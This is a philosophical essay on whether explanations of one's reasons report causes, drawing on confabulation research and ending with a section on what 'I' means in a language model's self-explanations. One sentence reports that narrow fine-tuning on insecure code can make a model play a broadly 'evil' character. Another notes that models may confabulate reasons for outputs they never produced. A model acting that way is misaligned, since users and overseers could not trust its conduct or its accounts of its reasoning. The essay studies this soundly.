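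In *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, Mendelovici sums up Dennett's position as the view that beliefs are useful for prediction but no more real than centres of gravity. A sailor can use a ship's centre of gravity to work out whether the ship will capsize, though nobody would find that centre by cutting the ship open. Dennett himself put more emphasis on the reality of the patterns in what people do. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. Human behaviour contains plenty of patterns by that standard.

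An adviser who says "because it is cheaper" would then be placing his recommendation in a pattern that anyone could check by watching him work. Across many customers and lists, he tends to recommend the cheaper fare. Something in his brain must produce this regularity, as Dennett would agree, but it doesn't have to be an item that corresponds to his belief about the fare.

This view has more trouble meeting Davidson's challenge about a single occasion. Watching the adviser for a year may show that he usually goes by price and occasionally by the bonus, without showing which one moved him last Tuesday, when both favoured the train. Dennett accepts that two conflicting interpretations of a person can fit all the behaviour equally well, and that sometimes nothing settles which is right. This is believable for vague or half-formed motives, but it is less believable that there was no fact about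 why Alice came to the office if she spent the whole journey thinking about what to say to her assistant and never thought about e-mail. Those thoughts are part of the evidence, and a pattern drawn only from her outward behaviour leaves them out.

### Answering by looking at the world

The customer might have asked a simpler question, such as "Do you think the train is cheaper?" The adviser would answer by checking the list, not by examining his own mind. Gareth Evans made this observation in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same outward facts as I would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", because I look through the question about my mind to a question about the world.

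Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), used Evans's observation to explain why people can speak with special authority about their own attitudes. When I consider whether there will be a war, I am making up my mind, and my answer is the conclusion I reach. I don't need evidence about myself, because my beliefs are up to me in a way that yours aren't. When I say "I believe there will be a war", I commit myself to the claim that there will be one, and you can ask me to defend that claim.

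Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who learns that she feels betrayed by someone. She accepts this because it explains her behaviour, as she might accept a diagnosis of somebody else. But when she considers what that person did, she finds no betrayal. She can correctly report that she feels betrayed, but she can't endorse the attitude based on her own view of what happened. On Moran's view, the ordinary authority of "I believe" comes from the speaker's ability to endorse the belief by considering the reasons for it.

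Dorit Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* (2004) deals with a wider class of remarks, which she calls avowals, such as "I'm so glad to see you!" Someone who says this expresses gladness, much as a smile would, and it would be odd to ask her how she knows. Unlike a smile, though, the sentence is true or false, and it is false if she isn't glad. Bar-On can therefore explain why we rarely question such remarks, and she doesn't have to suppose that people observe their own minds unusually well.

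On both accounts, a person can speak with authority about her own mind without knowing anything about how it works. But causes still play some part. A smile put on for a photograph doesn't express gladness, apparently because gladness didn't produce it. If "I'm so glad to see you!" likewise expresses gladness only when gladness produces it, a hearer who takes the remark as sincere can infer that gladness led the speaker to make it, even though the remark doesn't describe its own cause.

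This may not extend from attitudes to reasons. It works best for reasons people hold now. If the customer asks, "Why do you think the train will be late?", the adviser can consider what supports that conclusion and reply that there is snow in the mountains. In replying, he may come to base his opinion on the snow, even if he first formed it in some other way. His answer then correctly states his current reason for thinking so.

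"Why *did* you recommend the train?" is a question about something that has already happened. The adviser can answer it in the same way, by looking at the list and seeing what favours the train. He will find that it is cheaper, and by saying so he takes on a commitment. If the customer points out a cheaper coach, he ought to withdraw the recommendation or find another reason for it. If he actually chose the train for its place on the list, his commitment is still genuine, but it doesn't change how he chose.

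Mendelovici gives the speaker even more authority. She starts from the fact that people often believe more than they have in mind. A philosopher who thinks "the mental supervenes on the physical" (roughly, that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically) may have only a hazy sense of "supervenes" at that moment, yet others hold him to the full definition. Mendelovici argues that he does believe the full version, because on reflection he would accept it as what he meant. She compares this to a stop sign, which means *stop* because people take it to mean that.

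She then applies the idea to the beliefs and desires that people have when they aren't thinking about them. On her account, being disposed to accept a belief or desire as one's own makes it one's own. A driver may have a sudden, intrusive desire to steer off the road, but he doesn't accept it as his own, so it isn't among his lasting desires. She admits that this leaves some attitudes indeterminate, since it isn't clear how much reflection should count. A man asked what he means by "bachelor" might say "an unmarried man" on one occasion and "a man who is available for marriage" on another, so it may be unclear whether he thinks the Pope is one.

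If Mendelovici is right, people can hardly be wrong about some of their own attitudes, since taking themselves to have those attitudes is enough to have them. But they may still be wrong about which attitude led them to act. Mendelovici discusses Sue, who wants a job, believes that she will get it if she bribes the recruiter, and bribes him. In her view, the desire and the belief explain the bribe because Sue can conclude from them that bribing him would be good. Suppose that Sue also wanted to spite a rival candidate, and accepts both desires as her own. Her accepting them doesn't determine which one she acted on. Disowning a desire also doesn't prevent it from causing an action. If a driver had an intrusive urge to turn the wheel and one day did so, we wouldn't rule out the urge as the cause just because he had never accepted it.

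### "Because" without a mechanism

In *Presumptuous Naturalism*, Hutto accepts more of Davidson's argument than the other critics do. In his example, a man has promised his wife that he will wash the dishes before five o'clock. Then a friend calls to say he is coming to tea at four. The cups are at the bottom of the pile, and the man doesn't want his friend to see the mess, so he washes up. He has two reasons for doing so, and the visit is the decisive one.

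Hutto denies that someone who says "I washed up because my friend was coming" is committed to *productive* causation, in which a cause generates its effect through a continuous process, as when a moving billiard ball pushes another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thinks human action requires this kind of causation. It also leads to a well-known puzzle, because if the speaker's neurons are enough to move his arms, his wish seems to contribute nothing. Hutto says that if everyday explanations never mentioned productive causation, they wouldn't compete with neuroscience and the puzzle wouldn't arise.

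Hutto offers a possible alternative, the "programme explanations" of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When a fragile glass breaks, the bonds between its molecules cause the break. "It broke because it was fragile" doesn't describe those bonds, but it implies that the glass had some structure that would make it break when struck. "Because my friend was coming" might similarly imply that something was in place to get the washing-up done, without describing what caused it. Hutto doesn't claim that this account is correct. His argument requires only that people could mean this and go on explaining one another exactly as they do now.

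Kim objects that such an account is too weak for a sentence like "She winced because she felt a sudden pain in the elbow." Hutto replies that Kim assumes what he has to prove. He also doubts that experience supports Kim, because people rarely notice themselves producing their actions. They are more likely to notice when they lose the sense of producing them and their own movements feel alien.

Hutto concedes that many people, if asked, would say that thoughts produce actions mechanically, but he thinks they get this from a general picture of the world as a machine. In his view, what people tell a philosopher about minds is poor evidence of what they commit themselves to when they explain an everyday action, such as doing the washing-up. Gall reaches a similar position, drawing on Dennett and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, and suggests that everyday psychology has its own notion of causality,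 distinct from the physical one.

Hutto's argument works against Kim, but it doesn't remove causes altogether. In a programme explanation, something still causes the effect, and the property we mention guarantees that this cause is present. If the man had forgotten about his friend and washed up out of boredom, "because my friend was coming" would be false because of how he came to wash up. Hutto's argument removes only a theory of how causes operate, and people who give reasons probably never had such a theory.

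Egan directs her evidence at philosophers who say that everyday explanations don't cite causes. She thinks the burden of proof is on them, since the "because" in these explanations seems to work just as it does in explanations of fires. But the word alone is weak evidence of a cause, since it also appears in explanations that don't cite one, such as "Nine isn't a prime number because three divides it."

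Her evidence from social psychology is better. Attribution theorists have argued that people's self-esteem and susceptibility to depression depend on whether they attribute their successes and failures to something in themselves or to outside conditions such as luck. This suggests that people treat inner and outer factors as competing answers to the same question about what was responsible. Hutto could reply that people asked about causes will naturally talk about causes. And someone who blames her own character for a failure needn't have any view about whether character causes bodily movements. So this research counts against the purely non-causal views, but hardly at all against Hutto's.

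An adviser can say, "The low fare was a point in the train's favour, but it had no effect on what I recommended." But he contradicts himself if he says he recommended the train "because it is cheaper" and adds that price had no bearing on his recommendation. If giving a reason only meant citing a point in the action's favour, both remarks should be equally acceptable.

### What would make the report false

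Each view implies something different about when "I recommended the train because it is cheaper" is false.

| What the adviser is doing | Must the recommendation have depended on price? | Must an inner state about price have helped to cause it? | The report is false if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing what he saw in the train | no | no | he was not recommending it as a way to save money |
| Placing the recommendation in a pattern | usually, over many cases | no | his recommendations do not generally go with price |
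| Taking on a commitment | no | no | he does not accept the low fare as a reason to recommend the train |
| Saying what was relevant to how it came about | usually | something must have done the work, though perhaps not the belief itself | nothing connected with the price played a part |
| Naming a cause | not if he had a backup reason | yes | his belief about the fare and his wish to save money did not lead to it in the right way |

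None of the views includes the discrete-state claim or the method claim. Even Davidson, who makes the strongest claim in the table, requires only that the adviser's attitudes caused the recommendation.

The views disagree about an adviser who picked a train out of habit because it was the top entry, then looked at the fares and sincerely said he chose it "because it is cheaper". His answer is wrong if giving a reason describes what caused the choice, but not if it only commits him to defending the choice. Most customers who found out would say he had given them the wrong reason, even if they agreed that the train was a good choice and he was still prepared to defend it.

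## Whether people's reports of their reasons are guesses from a theory of mind

Suppose an adviser picks the top entry out of habit, then sincerely says he chose it for its price. He may have drawn that explanation from a general understanding of why people recommend things, as a colleague watching him would. Philosophers call a report theory-laden if the reporter's own concepts and assumptions shape it, so that it isn't a direct reading of an inner state. The idea that all our reports about our own minds are theory-laden owes a lot to a story the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956.

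### Jones and his theory

Sellars attacked the view that people can't be wrong about what they believe or seem to remember. On that view, I may be wrong about having climbed a mountain, but not about believing that I did.

Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, retell Wilfrid Sellars's story about people who can talk only about public things, such as rocks and what their neighbours do, and have no words for thoughts. A genius called Jones wonders why his neighbours behave intelligently even when they aren't talking themselves through what they are doing. He suggests that something like speech goes on inside them, and that talking aloud is the last step of a process that begins there. Jones has never observed this inner speech, but he posits it to explain behaviour, much as scientists posited molecules to explain how gases behave.

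In the last stage, Jones's friends apply the theory to themselves. At first they use the same evidence they would use for anyone else, so Dick might see himself fetching an umbrella and conclude that he is thinking it will rain. Jones then trains Dick to report his thoughts without this evidence. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour supports the report, and he frowns when the behaviour doesn't support it. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking without watching himself, and he is usually right. People begin to say that each of them has privileged access to his own thoughts.

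Nobody supposes that this happened, but if it had, these people would talk about their thoughts just as we do. Stich and his co-author describe two ways their reports could still be wrong. Dick's training might fail on some occasion, so that he reports a thought he isn't having. Or Jones's theory might be bad, and then every report that uses it could be false.

By the end of the story, though, Dick has a way of finding out what he thinks that his neighbours lack, so he isn't guessing, even if he has to describe what he finds in Jones's terms. Similarly, a radiologist needs to know some anatomy to see a fracture on an X-ray, but she still has to look at the X-ray. A report can be theory-laden and still contain information that an outsider doesn't have.

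An obvious objection is that nobody teaches children a theory of the mind. Stich and Ravenscroft say that if you asked your neighbour to state the theory she had taught her children, she wouldn't know what you were talking about. The usual answer is that people may use a theory without being able to state it. Jerry Fodor illustrated this kind of explanation in 1968 with a little man in the head who, whenever we want to tie our shoes, fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows the instructions. The serious suggestion, without the little man, is that the brain stores instructions its owner has never read. But in some senses of the term, "folk psychology" is not a set of claims, so it can't be false.

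In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland described an introspective judgement as a learned habit of responding to one's inner states with certain concepts. Such a judgement can be no better than the theory that supplies the concepts. Churchland thought everyday psychology was a poor theory, so he gave little weight to people's claims that they could simply notice their own beliefs.

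People have made this kind of mistake before. A patient in 1600 might have sincerely said that she could feel an excess of black bile. She would have been wrong because the medical theory she had learned was wrong, though her doctor could still have learned from her report that she was miserable. Churchland's argument shows that a class of self-reports could be false in this way, but how vulnerable each one is to this error depends on how much theory it contains. If Egan is right that ordinary speakers have no view about how beliefs are built, "I think it will rain" contains much less theory than the patient's claim about black bile.

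### Turning mindreading on oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that people can introspect their own beliefs, intentions and other attitudes. He compares four accounts of how self-knowledge is related to mindreading, the everyday ability to work out what other people think. Three of them allow such introspection. On the fourth, which he defends, we learn about our attitudes by quickly and unconsciously turning mindreading on ourselves.

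He does think people can introspect what they perceive and imagine, which gives them more to interpret in their own case than in other people's. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge* (2011) gives inner speech and visual imagery as examples. Suppose the adviser silently says "the train's cheaper" to himself. On this view, he interprets the sentence much as he would if a colleague had said it aloud. It could express a belief, or he might be rehearsing a sales pitch or remembering what his manager told him.

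The National Humanities Center essay argues that defenders of direct self-knowledge can't borrow a reply from philosophers of perception, who say that we see tables directly, however much unconscious processing the brain does first. Defenders of direct self-knowledge claim that it differs *in kind* from knowledge of others, and psychologists can test that comparison.

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from mistakes people make about their own attitudes. Peters (2017) mentions experiments in which people's posture or nodding affected which attitudes they ascribed to themselves. They didn't realize they were interpreting themselves, so Carruthers concludes that our feeling of knowing our attitudes directly is no evidence that we do. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that we always interpret ourselves. Similarly, a woman may be unable to tell whether she remembers her third birthday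 or has only seen the photographs, and still remember her tenth.

### Stockings, detergent and a spilled cup of coffee

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging whether a given sort of cause would plausibly lead to that sort of response, not by consulting a memory of how they made the choice. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then quickly checked that the party wasn't full of people he dislikes.

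They found their best-known result, the effect of position on shoppers, by accident while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Those who denied that position had mattered usually gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a madman.

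In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

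People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

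That match between participants and outsiders is the most important part of the argument, and Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to test it. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it mentioned excellent academic results, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and said how each factor had influenced each judgement. Other people, the observers, saw no file and answered only general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

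The experimenters then compared the averages. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

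Readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson attributed both groups' accuracy to shared ideas about what ought to count as a sign of intelligence. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess would be.

This standard is demanding but sensible, for the same reason that a customer learns little from an adviser who tells everyone "because it is cheaper."

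### Objections to the tests

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. The shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In some studies, the hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, and people may have been right that another mattered more. The experimenters' predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Nisbett and Wilson also said their studies didn't show that people could never report their reasons accurately, and Wilson later conceded that the paper had claimed too much.

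In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that the theory was almost impossible to refute, because it treats an accurate report as a lucky guess from a general theory. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes.

Each correlation in the table compares five pairs of averages, one for each factor. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If every reader exaggerated the effect of the spilled coffee, but the readers it had affected exaggerated more, the average would be wrong while the individual reports still contained useful information.

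*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), by John Adair and Barry Spinner, pointed out a problem with the comparison with observers. If readers and observers give the same answers, the readers may be using a general theory, as the observers are, or they may be noticing what influenced them in a case where the theory happens to be right. The readers' 0.94 for intelligence fits both explanations. This objection does little to defend the readers' answers about the other three judgements, where they did badly.

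Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection in "Unconscious Influences on Decision Making" (2014), a critical review of the field. They held that a fair test of awareness must be reliable, come soon after the decision, be sensitive enough to pick up whatever people know, and ask about what actually drove the decision. They thought the stocking study failed the last requirement. Shoppers tend to look along a row from left to right, and if they prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the best so far, they will often end up with the last one. On this account, shoppers choose by comparing quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which they look, but the interviewer asked about position. Nisbett and Wilson had considered a similar explanation, that people were carrying over a habit of shopping around before committing themselves.

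Newell and Shanks can defend part of what the shoppers said. "I chose these because they were sheerer" can't be right, since the stockings were identical, but "because I *thought* they were sheerer" may be, as in Othello's case. They can't defend the shoppers' denials that position affected their choice, since many people would have chosen a different pair if the interviewer had swapped the stockings around.

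### Defending a choice one never made

The studies so far show only statistically that people were wrong. Nobody could tell whether position had swayed a particular shopper, since about a quarter of people would choose the right-most of four pairs by chance. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet nobody had built a continuing programme of experiments on it. They offered their own method, which they called choice blindness.

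In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *rejected*, and then asked why they had chosen it. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they wanted.

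People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of the 354 switched trials analysed, or 13%. Even counting what they said in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26% of the switches. They were no better at noticing switches between faces that looked quite different than between similar ones. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch if someone had tried it on them.

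Independent raters, who didn't know which trials were which, found no difference in how confident, detailed or emotional people were when explaining their choice of faces they had chosen and faces they hadn't. Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. This is confabulation, a false account that the speaker doesn't know is made up. A few people instead praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding, so some trace of their original choice had survived.

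Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is normal, and that truthful reports of reasons are what need explaining. Their results don't establish this, because confabulated reports may be indistinguishable from truthful ones even if most reports are truthful. If they are indistinguishable, though, a listener can't assume a report is true because it is confident and detailed.

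The participants may also have answered a slightly different question, which is what makes the face in the photograph attractive. A person who holds a photograph and trusts the experimenter can answer that by looking at the face. Evans described this transparency, and it misled people here because someone had switched the photograph.

Johansson and colleagues knew that a more sensitive test would probably have found more people who noticed something. They chose to rely mainly on what people said unprompted, because in ordinary life nobody questions people carefully after they make a choice.

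Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested the effect of careful questioning. They report that 79.6% of switches went undetected in the original procedure, which they repeated with an expert interviewer who helped people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches. They conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but can become aware by learning to attend in the right way.

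This result is strong evidence that the information has not been lost, but it is less clear what people recovered. Describing a choice at length may help someone remember the face, and a person who remembers the face will notice the switch whether or not she knows why she preferred that face.

### The chicken and the shovel

A vivid example of confabulation comes from patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In these patients, one half can receive information that the other lacks. What they see to the left of the point they are looking at goes to the right half, which also has most of the control over the left hand. In most people, though, the left half controls speech.

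The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement to test a patient known as P.S. in the 1970s. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half, and asked him to pick related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he answered at once that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

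The half of his brain that controlled speech had seen the shovel but not the snow. He could have said "I don't know", but he gave an explanation that fitted all the information available to that half. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left half of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter", which makes up an account of whatever the person does.

The case of P.S. is better evidence that the brain can work this way than that it usually does. He was one of a very small number of patients, and his operation had cut the route by which information about the snow would normally have reached his speech. People with intact brains may also have an interpreter, but it may receive much more of the relevant information. The case does show that a person can answer fluently and without hesitation even when they had no access to the cause.

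### Reports made while thinking

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied problem-solving, thought the whole debate had lumped good reports together with bad ones. In "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) and a 1984 book, they argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they are still attending to it. For example, someone doing long multiplication can say each step aloud. People become unreliable when an experimenter asks later, or asks for something they never attended to, such as a general explanation of their behaviour. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats the two sides as typical of how polarised psychologists have been about introspection, and quotes the book's verdict that verbal reports should "reassume their position as a rich source of data".

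In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, to test whether thinking aloud changes people's thinking. People who only said their thoughts aloud did about as well at their tasks as people who worked in silence. But people who were told to *explain* their thoughts did better on average. Asking people for reasons seems to make them do extra thinking, and some of the reasons they give may come from that extra thinking.

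On this account, we should expect most of the failures in the 1977 paper, because the experimenters asked about influences that people had probably never attended to, and asked after the decision was over. *Telling Just What We Know* similarly argues that sceptics have mistaken reasoning and retrospection for introspection. If that is right, the shoppers were poor at reconstructing a choice but may have been able to report it accurately while making it. However, the argument is philosophical, and reanalysing the stocking data can't confirm it.

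The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much about their own minds that observers don't, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They called this knowledge of *content* and denied only that it was knowledge of *process*. In an experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. Most thought of the solution, swinging one cord like a pendulum, soon after Maier casually brushed against one of the cords. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that he had pictured the monkeys, but not that picturing them was how he had solved the problem.

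An adviser who thought aloud might say, "Coach, forty pounds. Train, thirty-five. Train, then." This would be good evidence for the method claim but not for the dependence claim, because he might have chosen the top entry whatever the fares were.

### What a confabulator must be claiming

A report of one's reasons can be unreliable and still be a claim about causes, just as astrologers' predictions are unreliable but are still predictions. So even if shoppers merely mention whatever would make their choice look sensible, these experiments don't show that people who give reasons aren't describing causes.

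The charge of confabulation depends on the reports being about causes, since a report can be wrong about what caused a choice only if it makes some claim about the cause. If "I chose these for the knit" meant only that the knit was a point in the stockings' favour, the four-to-one preference for the right-hand pair would have no bearing on whether the report was true. Nisbett and Wilson recognized this and called the reports "assertions about mental events". A philosopher who thinks that reasons aren't causes can't use their results as support, because the results count against the reports only if people were trying to name a cause.

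The experiments differ in how much a speaker must be claiming for the report to be false. A shopper who says that position made no difference to her choice is wrong if a different arrangement would have changed it. P.S. was right that a shovel is useful for cleaning a chicken shed, so his answer is false only if he meant it to explain how he came to point at the shovel. In the choice-blindness experiment, a man who explains his choice by praising the dark hair of a woman he rejected is wrong on almost any view of what reasons are, since he never chose her. So although choice blindness is excellent evidence that people can be sincerely mistaken, it is rather poor evidence about whether reports of reasons describe causes.

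A defender of the non-causal view could say that people talk about causes only when a psychologist asks them directly about position or word pairs. This is believable for the direct questions. But the defender must then also accept that most of what the shoppers volunteered was not confabulation, and that P.S.'s answer may not have been either.

All of these results could hold without speakers making the discrete-state claim, even if a theory of mind helped to produce their reports. A doctor relies on a good deal of biology to reach the diagnosis "You have tonsillitis", but the diagnosis doesn't state that biology.

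The experiments also support Churchland less than they seem to. They show that people often pick the wrong cause, not that the kinds of cause people cite don't exist. Nisbett and Wilson explained the mistakes by what participants had noticed, remembered and found plausible, and Jones would have recognised explanations of that sort. Nisbett and Wilson thought people usually go wrong by applying a reasonable everyday theory about why people do things to an occasion it doesn't fit, rather than by holding a wrong theory.

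## Who is speaking when a language model says "I"

A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings is still the person who chose them. When a language model writes "I recommended the train because it is cheaper", it is harder to say who or what "I" refers to, or whether the model is reporting anything. If "I" doesn't refer to whatever produced the recommendation, the explanation reveals nothing about how that thing works. The same is true if the sentence only looks like a report, as a line of dialogue in a novel does.

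### The network, the conversation and the character

The same trained network takes part in a huge number of conversations at once, and it may be recommending the train to one customer and the coach to another. This makes it hard to treat the network as the speaker, although it is the obvious candidate because it is what the developer names and releases. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists David Chalmers's reasons for ruling it out. The network is an abstract mathematical function, which needn't be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would fit it.

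The computer that runs the network is also a poor candidate for the speaker. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on several conversations at the same time.

Many philosophers therefore identify the speaker with a virtual instance, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, defends a variant in which we talk to a "thread" held together by the memory of the conversation. If a service switches from a fast model to a slower one halfway through, on his view the customer is still talking to the same thing, because the second model takes over the first one's record of the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though no single machine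 holds it. Chalmers calls the thread a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, meaning roughly that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it does.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no lasting speaker exists. In his view, only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one processing step to the next, and that is too little to make a lasting speaker. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on numbers it computed for earlier text. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st piece of a text, it has 64,000 links to earlier pieces, and each link carries 128 numbers. Birch could answer that a program can delete these numbers and recompute them from the transcript, which nobody can do with a person's memories.

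The customer may instead be talking to a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the "simulator", which is the network and the program that picks its words, from the characters it can produce, such as the helpful travel adviser. If the customer asked for a surly ticket clerk, the same network would produce one, and the clerk might give a different reason for the same recommendation. Shanahan and colleagues think it is wrong to ascribe beliefs or goals to the system itself, though a character can appear to have them.

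An actor in a play about a travel agency might say, "I recommended the train because it is cheaper." That could be true of the character, but the actor said it because it was in the script. We could ask the actor about this after the show. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot has no self apart from its roles that we could ask, because "it is role-play all the way down". But they accept that the difference between doing something and playing someone who does it starts to seem unimportant once the system can send e-mails or use the web. For example, a chatbot playing someone who books a ticket may really book it.

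More recent work has made these characters look less fleeting. Beckmann and Butlin point out that developers train models to play one assistant by default, and that researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to personalities. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it play a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further candidates seriously: the character within one conversation, and the character across all of a model's conversations.

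Each candidate makes different internals relevant.

| If "I" refers to | The internals that matter | "I recommended the train because it is cheaper" is about |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | the weights, which are the same in every conversation | at most a general tendency to favour cheap fares |
| The network's run in this conversation | the activations computed during the conversation | how this recommendation came about |
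| A character, as in fiction | none | what the adviser in the story had as a reason |
| A character, as a pattern in the network | the activity that sustains that personality | whether that activity led to the recommendation |

A model may not use "I" in the same way every time. "I was released in March" seems to be about the network, and "I mentioned the coach earlier" about the conversation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) allows that the word may refer to a model, a service, a character, a session or a role, and doubts only whether any of these experiences anything. Whether or not they do, when the report is about a single recommendation, the best candidate for "I" is the model's run in that conversation. The run includes the processing that led to the word "train", whereas the weights alone can't explain why this customer got a different answer from the last one.

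We learn little by asking the model which of these it is, because developers can train it to give any of several answers. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five accounts of what they are: their weights, a single instance, a family of models, a goal, or a preference.

Some language models distinguish their own words from other text, at least in a sense. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as part of the instructions. Of 25 models, 13 represented their "own" message differently from the others. Seven could also identify which messages were theirs, and all seven were among the 13. When the researchers removed this difference from the internal representations of six models, those models stopped identifying the messages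 as their own. But the difference depends on where a message is placed in the conversation, not on who wrote it, and the researchers had supplied the text. A model could therefore treat a recommendation it never made as its own and explain it, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choosing faces they had rejected.

### Whether the model asserts anything

Even if "I" refers to the run of the model that produces the conversation, the sentence might not be that run's report. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If a model doesn't make decisions or have beliefs and intentions, its sentences aren't assertions, even when they are grammatical.

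Accountability raises a similar doubt. People can blame an adviser who says "I know" and turns out to be wrong, as Austin pointed out, but it is unclear what blaming a chatbot would mean. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares given by the chatbot on its website. One could take this to mean that the airline, rather than the chatbot, made the assertion.

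Defenders of chatbots have a good reply to the argument about intentions. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) quotes an example from Freiman and Miller about an airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn that their gate has changed whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement, and they apparently learn it in the same way. We can reserve "assertion" for people and call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", but the passengers will still go to the right gate.

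Almotahari agrees that the argument about intentions may settle only a dispute over words, but he thinks assertion and quasi-assertion differ in another way. When one person tells another something, they normally cooperate in Grice's sense, which involves a kind of respect because the speaker fits what they say to what the hearer wants to know. We owe the same respect to anyone who shows it to us in a shared activity. He argues that we don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us, and without it they can't cooperate or assert. A chatbot might then be more like a clock, which lets us find out the time without vouching for it.

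The argument seems to get the order wrong, because we would need to settle the disputed question of whether a model takes account of our goals before we could know whether we owe it respect. A defender of chatbots could say that a model trained to give relevant and informative answers comes close enough to doing that. Almotahari would reply that anything close enough must have the moral standing that goes with respect, and that models lack it. People who take the welfare of AI systems seriously may dispute that last claim.

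Some positions fall in between. Mallory, in "Fictionalism about Chatbots" (2023), treats a chatbot's output as part of a game of make-believe from which people can still learn facts, and connects this with how scientists learn from their instruments. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in "Chatting with Bots" (2026), find the arguments on both sides weighty. They reject both the make-believe view and the view that the chatbot merely speaks on someone else's behalf. They propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they draw from how children learn to assert things. A two-year-old who says "doggy gone" can inform her parents that the dog has left, though nobody would hold her to it as they would an adult.

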